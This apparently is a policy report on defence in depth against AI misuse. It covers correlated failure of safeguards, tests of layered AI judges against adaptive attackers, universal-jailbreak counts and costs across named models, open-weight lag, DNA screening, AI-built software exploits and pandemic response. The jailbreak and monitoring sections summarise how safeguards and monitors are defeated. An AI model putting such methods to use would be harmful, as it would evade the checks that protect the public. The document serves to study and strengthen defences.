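AI companies have borrowed the idea of defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle of its safety work. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attempts and fail independently, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If 5% of attempts also meet a common-cause failure, a single weakness that defeats every layer, the share rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is some fifty times as high.

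| Layers | All failures independent | 5% of attempts defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

If three layers share a weakness, adding a fourth with the same weakness blocks almost no additional attempts at misuse. Halving the shared weakness would cut the share of attempts that get through three layers to about 2.6%.

Engineers use the term "beta factor" for the proportion of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other components. If three layers each fail 10% of the time and the beta factor is 0.1, the shared cause alone lets through 1% of attempts, ten times the 0.1% you get by multiplying the three failure rates.

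To find shared causes of failure, engineers study past breakdowns and list what the components share, such as a site, power supply, manufacturer, software or maintenance crew. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and then a tsunami flooded most of its emergency generators. Having several generators did not help much because the same water could reach them. Engineers usually reduce this risk by keeping components apart and using different designs.

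Attackers look for the weakest point in a set of safeguards, unlike natural hazards such as tsunamis. If a model wrongly answers one dangerous request in a thousand, an ordinary user will rarely see it happen, but an attacker who discovers which request works can use it every time. Attackers also share what they find, so others can use the same request.

### What happens when researchers test layers together

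Most tests measure one safeguard at a time, so they cannot show whether several fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Some were language models that judge whether to allow the proposed action. Another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

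| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together gave as much protection as about 1.3 independent layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), while the rules and the judge gave as much as two. Yang also found that improving a single layer may not strengthen the whole system. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but it caught no dangerous action that a group of three judges had missed.

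These results favour combining safeguards that work in different ways over repeating one kind. They do not show that the combination would withstand an attacker, because nobody in Yang's test was adapting to the defences. Even without an attacker, the fixed rules alone missed 53% of the cases in one outside set.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) used an adaptive attacker, a program that searched for ways past the defences. They put seven safeguards around small, older open-weight models and tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. They also tested six combinations of the safeguards on one of the models. In the five where the test could detect a difference, the combined defences failed about 7 to 10 percentage points more often than separate tests of each layer had predicted.

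The seven layers together let through 2.3% of the harmful requests. The best layer alone let through 3.0%, so the other six added little, if anything. Four of the seven blocked almost none of the attacker's requests. A second method of attack got past the best layer 19% of the time. The models were too old for these percentages to describe current products, but the experiment shows that a defence with seven layers can still depend on just one of them.

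Using AI to supervise AI may make shared failures more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models make more similar errors as they become more capable. A second AI judge may therefore add less protection in future than a company would expect from that judge's own test score.

### Which layers an attacker can avoid

A small group using AI to help make and release a pathogen could face safeguards at several points, and so could a criminal using it to break into a hospital's computers.

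| Layer | Pathogen | Hospital computers | If the attacker runs an open-weight model | If the provider is in a holdout state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | The model refuses to help | The model refuses to help | Filters vanish and refusals are removable | Depend on that provider |
| Account checks and monitoring | The AI company spots the user and closes the account | The same | Vanish | Depend on that provider |
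| Control of materials | DNA suppliers screen orders and customers | Little to control | Remains | Remains, unless the supplier is also in a holdout state |
| Detection by the target | Doctors and wastewater monitoring find the outbreak | Hospital staff notice the intrusion | Remains | Remains |

If each of the four layers against the pathogen independently stopped 90% of attempts, only 0.01% would succeed. An open-weight model removes two of those layers, which raises the success rate to 1%. The hospital has three layers, so losing two raises the rate from 0.1% to 10%. Downloading one model can therefore defeat several safeguards at once, as the tsunami did.

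An attacker who rents computers to run the model may have to pass the rental company's account checks, but that company may not be able to see what the model is writing. A provider in a holdout state might have good safeguards for its own reasons, but other governments could not require them and might not learn about a suspicious user.

Developers are trying to build protection into open-weight models, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that this worked well in open-weight models that handle proteins, but that the protection might not survive further training by whoever downloaded the model.

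### How well model safeguards hold

Evaluators often look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested. But the expert time AISI needed to find one for biological misuse had risen fortyfold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a rise from about ten minutes to seven hours over a similar period. Davies leads the AISI team that attacks models, so this is not independent confirmation.

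The improvement seems to come from work on safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to break. Davies found that capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, offers the most useful comparison of companies. It describes a test of 1,500 attacks on each of four models, using harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in one field.

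| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

FAR.AI credits the two stronger results to several independent layers working together. That is plausible, but FAR.AI compared finished products, so the results do not show how much each layer contributed or whether the layers were independent. It also used readily available attacks and left out more complex and expensive ones.

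More determined attackers have more success against safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI's testers later needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

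The gap between companies' safeguards matters as much as the best score. An attacker needs only one sufficiently capable model, so two strong products give limited protection while a third costs $58 to break. A common minimum standard would help even without a treaty, since a few companies in a few countries make most of the leading closed models.

### The dispute over sophisticated users

Eric Rescorla, an internet security specialist, thinks policymakers should not expect model safeguards to stop capable attackers. In his July 2026 working draft, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, he calls guardrails "modestly effective" for models that companies host. But a sophisticated user can switch to an open-weight model and strip out its safeguards with little loss of performance, and altered versions of popular models are already widely available. Later discoveries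 can also make a released model less safe than it first seemed.

Rescorla concludes that guardrails can at best force such attackers to supply their own computers and accept slightly weaker AI. Defences against biological and chemical weapons would then have to work mainly in the physical world, by restricting materials and detecting attempts to obtain them. Against cyberattacks, Rescorla prioritises protecting widely used open-source software and critical systems such as hospitals.

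AI companies can accept much of this and still defend their safeguards. A company that hosts a model can watch how people use it and repair a weakness for everyone at once. AISI gives its findings to the companies so that they can make these repairs. Making a jailbreak take hours of expert work should also stop many people who lack the skill or patience. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

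The two sides are partly talking about different attackers. In the earlier example, 990 amateurs produced about half a successful attack a year and ten professional teams produced five. If an unprotected model raised the amateurs' chance of success from 5% to 25%, they would succeed about 2.5 times a year. Safeguards that kept this help from nine in ten amateurs would reduce that to about 0.7. The professionals would still succeed five times a year, using open-weight models.

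Guardrails may prevent much of the additional harm from amateurs, as long as they cannot easily use an open model altered to remove those guardrails. Their value also depends on whether the attacker's main obstacle is a lack of knowledge. For a nuclear weapon, the main obstacle is obtaining fissile material. For a biological weapon, Rescorla notes that many ingredients are easy to find but the laboratory work is difficult, so a model's advice could matter more.

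### Accounts caught and banned

Companies can also look for dangerous users. Hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved the model in summer 2025, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. Specialists who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these conversations.

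The bans show that monitoring finds some people, but not how many it misses, how many of those banned intended any harm, or how many opened another account. In some of the conversations, the model's own safeguards had failed and it had supplied dangerous information before the company caught the user.

Monitoring is difficult because attackers are rare. OpenAI reportedly handled more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. Suppose one in 10 million came from someone planning an attack, and a monitor caught 90% of those but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 180 correct alarms a day and about 2 million false ones. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy examined every alarm, 162 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones would remain, which human staff might be able to review. But if both checks made the same mistakes, the second would remove hardly any false alarms.

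Stricter blocking also hinders defenders. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. OpenAI executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public health workers and drug developers rely on the answers. Checking users' identities could reduce this conflict, because companies could then give a known laboratory more help than an anonymous account.

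### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening is the most important safeguard in the table that still works if an attacker switches to an open-weight model. A supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office (OSTP), requires researchers with federal life-sciences funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it does not bind privately funded buyers. It also covers benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they had not done so by July 2026, according to Legis1. Britain's 2024 screening guidance was voluntary.

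Many large suppliers already screen orders and keep records voluntarily, as GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* points out. But Gammack warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks can save money and win orders from suppliers that do them. Gammack's company sells synthetic DNA and wants Congress to make screening compulsory. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would require screening of both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

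Partial coverage protects much better against careless buyers than determined ones. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would succeed 24% of the time, but one who could find a supplier that does not screen would succeed every time.

Screening software also has trouble detecting dangerous sequences that don't resemble anything in its databases, and AI makes these easier to design. American standards were due to change on 13 October 2026 so that suppliers would check what a sequence does as well as what it resembles. Eleven days earlier, Ram noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had not issued its promised guidance. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to make screening by function compulsory, along with checks on people who buy benchtop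 DNA synthesisers.

The same AI system could therefore weaken two layers that seem unrelated. Suppose a model's safeguards fail 10% of the time, and DNA screening normally misses 10% of dangerous orders but 40% of those designed with the model's help. Then 4% of attempts would get past both layers, rather than the 1% expected from multiplying the usual failure rates.

### What would settle the question

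Records usually give a poor picture of how often safeguards fail together, because an attempt often ends at the first layer that blocks it. If a model refuses a request, nobody learns whether account monitoring would have flagged the user. In a closed test, companies could run each blocked attempt through the remaining layers and publish how often every layer failed. The attackers in these tests should be free to adapt to the whole system.

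Governments could run similar trials of the full chain against biological attack, using harmless sequences. The *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends auditing suppliers and testing how they screen orders and customers, because relying on suppliers to vouch for themselves left dangerous gaps. A trial would need about 3,000 independent attempts, all of them unsuccessful, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand gets through. Even that result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

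Results from different companies would also have to be comparable. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is and how easily someone could find and use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The draft focuses on cyberattacks and does not measure whether layers of safeguards fail together.

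A company could estimate how many attackers its account monitoring misses by comparing two separate detection systems. Suppose one catches 80 attackers, the other catches 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second system caught half of the first system's 80, so if the two work independently, it probably catches half of all attackers. That implies a total of 100. The two systems caught 90 between them, so 10 escaped both. If both tend to catch the same careless people, more than 10 escaped.

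Investigators should also record which model an attacker used and whether a hosted model had refused to help first. If most serious attackers turn out to use open-weight models, better safeguards on hosted ones will prevent few attacks, and the money would do more good in DNA screening and hospital security.

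## Can defenders adapt before dangerous capabilities spread?

Safeguards on hosted models matter much less once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Until then, only a few companies and their chosen partners have the new capability, and defenders can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. If it is long enough and defenders use it well, a society can live with holdouts that let dangerous models spread.

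### Why the window closes

Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models and controlling a fixed level of capability. The most advanced models need ever larger data centres, so a government can find the few companies that build them. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to help hack a power grid or make a pathogen, and the cost of building a model with any given capability falls quickly after the first company does so. Toner compares this to needing less uranium every year to make a nuclear bomb. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

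Toner opposes the indefinite nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against rogue actors, expecting it to be ineffective and to damage freedom. Before a dangerous capability spreads, Toner argues, governments should stockpile protective equipment, get new defensive tools into wide use and help infrastructure operators improve their security. To allow more time for this, Toner suggests that companies keep new capabilities private for longer and that researchers forecast dangerous capabilities before any model has them, so that preparations start earlier.

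Let F be the warning that forecasters give before a capability appears, L the lag before it spreads, and D the time that defenders need. They are ready in time if

F + L ≥ D

If a dangerous capability spreads six months after it first appears, a hospital group that needs two years to replace its old software has to start eighteen months before the capability exists.

### How long the window lasts

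Researchers usually estimate L by taking the best open-weight model and finding the age of the closed model that performs about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks with no active defenders, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

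Other estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4, an earlier Chinese model, was eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports a US government estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for the same model.

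| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models since January 2026 | General | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |

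A window of four to eight months is a reasonable summary for 2026, but these figures are based on past data, and a large jump at the frontier might take longer to copy. AISI gave this warning about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Less than five months after the announcement, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reported that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but American government testers also called GLM-5.3 the most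 capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay lengthened the defenders' head start by roughly a tenth.

A short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, also trailed American models by a wide margin at building exploits. The news site The Decoder found that result consistent with a lag of four to seven months. Defenders who have access to the newest models and use them therefore keep an advantage even after dangerous capabilities spread.

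The window can also close early if a thief copies a guarded model or another company offers the same capability with weak safeguards.

### When small groups can train their own

Defenders have little time to adapt because a company pays to train a model and then gives it away. If every company able to train a dangerous model kept it private, a criminal group would have to train its own, and defenders would have until the group could afford to do so.

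Better training methods reduce the cost every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, which means that reaching the same ability takes a sixth of the computing one year later. The studies that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold. If the price of computing stays the same, a training run that costs C today will cost C / gᵗ after t years, where g is the yearly gain. For a run that costs $100 million today:

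| Yearly gain | Cost after one year | After two years | After three years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | $1.7 million | $28,000 | $460 | 1.1 years |

If the cost of developing a dangerous capability falls sixfold a year, restraint by open-weight developers could give defenders about two and a half years to adapt, instead of several months, before a group with $1 million to spend can acquire it. This would require far fewer parties to cooperate than a universal agreement, but they would have to include Chinese companies that have built their popularity on open models. It would do little against a state that can already spend $100 million.

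The table leaves out costs that would slow a small group down. The group would have to pay for skilled staff, data and failed experiments as well as the final training run, and companies may keep the best new methods secret. On the other hand, chips may get cheaper, and the group could start from an existing open-weight model. Running a model also becomes easier. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

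Barnett accepts the same trend but, like the MIRI treaty, would restrict the research that makes training cheaper. If such restrictions slowed efficiency gains to 1.5 times a year, the cost would take about eleven years to fall from $100 million to $1 million. That is a far longer window than Toner hopes for, but it depends on stopping researchers everywhere from publishing better methods or developing them in secret.

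### Does more effort favour attackers or defenders?

Extra time helps defenders only if their work in that time achieves more than the attackers' work does. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that which side a technology favours can change as both sides invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

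A simplified example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance p of finding any one of them. Defenders fix every flaw they find. The attackers can break in if they find at least one flaw that the defenders missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

| Chance of finding each flaw (p) | Chance that attackers can break in |
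|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

Getting better at finding flaws mostly helps attackers while both sides search badly, because attackers need only one flaw. Once both sides search almost perfectly, though, hardly any flaws remain that only attackers know. *The zero-days are numbered*, by Firefox developer Mozilla, is optimistic for the same reason. It argues that attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, and that with AI, finding all of them takes little effort.

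The optimistic half of the table assumes that users install the fixes. If p is 99% but a computer has only 80% of the fixes, the attackers' chance of breaking in rises from 9% to 90%.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al.) says that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. This may be right about infrastructure because power and water companies often run old software and cannot easily shut down to update it, so better methods of finding flaws may help attackers more than the companies. In biology, the closest equivalent to a software fix is a vaccine, which takes much longer to make and deliver.

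*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* noted that people argued about releasing models largely from ideology because there was so little evidence on the balance between offence and defence. Some evidence is now available from cybersecurity.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Firefox is the best-documented success for defenders. Mozilla fixed 31 security flaws in April 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to *Who has access to Claude Mythos-tier models (and beyond) will redefine cybersecurity* (Buntz, 2026). Mythos Preview, an AI model, found 271 of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, according to *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (Help Net Security, 2026), and few organisations could assign that many. An earlier change to Firefox also helped. The AI repeatedly tried a method that outside researchers had once used to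 escape the browser's sandbox, which isolates each website from the rest of the computer, but the change blocked every attempt.

Figures for the whole industry are harder to interpret. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

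On these figures, the share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady, but the number doubled, from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the number for 2026 could grow as investigators discover attacks they missed. Neither number measures damage, since one flaw in a hospital's main system can matter more than hundreds in obscure programs. The databases also count flaws inconsistently. Buntz reported that only three of the 271 flaws Mythos Preview found in Firefox received their own entry in the standard public list.

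Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). This shows that a rich company can produce fixes much faster when AI finds the flaws, but the count doesn't measure how many customers installed the fixes or how many flaws remain.

Smaller teams seem to be falling behind. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% were marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The true share may be higher, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some of the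 reports may have been very recent. We can't tell how long repairs take without the date of each report and fix, but the totals suggest that the head start produced far more discoveries than repairs.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Attackers can also find a flaw by comparing the code before and after a published fix, then build an attack on computers that haven't installed the update. This used to take skilled people weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or longer to exploit, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*.

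AI has removed most of that delay. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them. The Decoder reported that this took about twelve hours in total and that the first attack was ready within an hour of the fix appearing in the public code. Users couldn't get the corrected version of Firefox for another 18 days. From 21 Windows fixes, the model built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the computer.

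By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. Epoch AI reports that its researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published code changes for six versions of Firefox, and it built a successful attack on every one for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page, according to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000. Good defences can therefore still raise an attacker's costs at least a hundredfold, though a better model might succeed.

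The attacks on Firefox also needed an unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 rediscovered each time. Mozilla had searched the browser months earlier with a slightly stronger model. The flaw may have been in newer code, but its survival is a reason to doubt that Firefox has reached the stage where defenders find nearly every flaw.

Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October and two days later explained how it would make such attacks harder. It plans to avoid publishing fixes for different layers of defence at the same time, so that an attacker who learns about one layer gets fewer clues about the next, according to Thomas in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. It already keeps some tests secret until users have the update.

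Firefox is an easy case for defenders because it updates itself. If attackers need two days to turn a fix into an attack, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix, the hospital is exposed for 28 days. When attackers needed a month, it would hardly have been exposed.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works well for software that one company can update for everyone. The evidence on fixes supports Papadatos where thousands of separate organisations have to act, and these include many of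 the targets where an attack would be most dangerous.

### Stopping an outbreak

AISI cautions that the lag it found in hacking ability is no guide to the lag in biology. Toner thinks the window for AI help with known pathogens has already opened, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices to make them. Defenders must then build laboratories, stockpiles and monitoring before the capability spreads, and if someone uses it anyway, they must respond faster than the disease spreads.

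Covid-19 shows how long each step of a response can take. The virus had probably been spreading for several weeks when Chinese doctors recognised a new disease in December 2019. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose of it in March. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December, almost eleven months after the sequence appeared. About half of the world's people had received a first dose by late 2021, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

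Design was already the fastest step, so AI that designs vaccines instantly would save only days. The larger delays came from trials, manufacturing and delivery. AI might help with these, for example by predicting which designs will fail, but people still have to give doses to volunteers, wait for results and fill vials. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to have a vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

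Even 100 days is slow against a pathogen that spreads quickly. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people and the number of infections doubles every five days. Doctors detect the outbreak on day 30, regulators authorise a vaccine 100 days later, and delivery takes another 100 days, which is much faster than during Covid-19. In the last column, masks, isolation and cleaner air slow the doubling to once every 20 days from the day of detection.

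| Day | Stage | Infections without other measures | Infections with other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attack | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | Detection | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| 130 | Vaccine authorised | Most of the world | About 205,000 |
| 230 | Vaccine delivered | – | About 6.6 million |

The vaccine comes too late unless something else slows the disease first. Protective equipment, better ventilation and drugs that work against many viruses are especially valuable for this because governments can prepare them without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Even with them, 6.6 million infections could be a catastrophe if the disease were as deadly as smallpox.

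Earlier detection helps at every later stage. If the outbreak were noticed on day 20 and every later step also happened ten days earlier, the infections in the last column would be three-quarters lower at each stage from detection to delivery. At this rate of spread, a monitoring system that can detect a disease when one person in 10,000 has it, instead of one in 1,000, would detect it about 17 days sooner. But an attacker could release the pathogen in many cities at once or choose one that spreads before people feel ill.

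Anthrax doesn't pass between people, so cases won't double every five days, but people who inhale the spores need antibiotics before they become seriously ill. American health agencies plan to get drugs to the whole population of a large city within 48 hours of deciding to do so. For pathogens like this, stockpiles and delivery matter much more than how quickly a new drug can be developed.

On this evidence, Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that attackers have the advantage in biology, at least for contagious diseases and with today's defences. Governments could change that by using the adaptation window to build monitoring and stockpiles, but these take years, and the measured lag for hacking is only months.

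### What to measure next

Investigators could count attacks before and after the publication of GLM-5.3's weights in August 2026, comparing products that update within days with products that take months. If attacks rose only on the slower products, governments should spend more on installing fixes than on finding flaws. Investigators would also need to know which model the attackers used, because other models improved that year too.

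Anthropic and other companies could publish when they report each flaw, when the maintainers fix it and when most users install the fix. Researchers could use each new model to search the same older version of a program for flaws. If a much stronger model found only a few flaws that earlier ones had missed, the program would be close to the point at which more effort favours defenders. Hundreds of new flaws would mean that it was still far from that point.

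In biology, testers need to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones at tasks that would help someone make a pathogen. Governments could also hold surprise drills, adding harmless genetic markers to wastewater and timing how long laboratories take to detect them. In the example above, there would be about 1,600 infections to contain if detection took 20 days and about 400,000 if it took 60.

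## How past regimes fared when some states stayed out or cheated

Governments have decades of experience with agreements that some states refused to join and others secretly broke, though none has yet had to deal with a country that broke an AI treaty. The best-documented agreements cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

| Agreement | Main states outside | Main known cheats | How others found out | What limited the damage |
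|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | India, Pakistan, Israel, and North Korea after it left | Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran | Inspectors, spies and exiles | Scarce material, pressure on allies, sanctions, force |
| Biological | Israel and a few others | Soviet Union | Defectors | Nobody used the weapons in a major war |
| Chemical | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | Syria | Attacks, inspectors' doubts, then a new government | Destruction of declared stocks, and the fall of the government |
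| Ozone | None today | Russia in the 1990s, later factories in China | Air monitoring and undercover investigators | Slow harm, aid, and action by the host government |

### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being, and all other members promised not to acquire any. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

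North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed its plutonium and found that it did not match what the country had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has kept building bombs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea has 60 warheads, twice as many as in 2023, the Dong-A Ilbo reported. South Korea estimates 80 to 120, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Seoul estimates North Korea has 120 nuclear warheads*.

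By SIPRI's figures, the four states outside the treaty together have about 510 warheads, or 4% of the world total of 12,187 given in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) reports that the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the treaty took effect, whereas some forecasts were for 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s.

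Those forecasts may have been wrong, and states that did not want a bomb were the most likely to join the treaty. In a 2016 statistical study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for which states chose to join, and still found that membership made states less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Export controls and American pressure also helped the treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers agreed to restrict nuclear exports after India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to end secret weapons work. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States, and that these countries usually give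 in before Washington imposes any. If so, judging sanctions only by the states that incurred them understates their effect, because those were mostly the states that were hardest to deter.

Nuclear inspections improved after they failed in Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes the response, an additional agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider powers in states that accept it. Members had time to learn from the failure because Iraq had not yet finished a bomb.

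### Iran, and what force achieved

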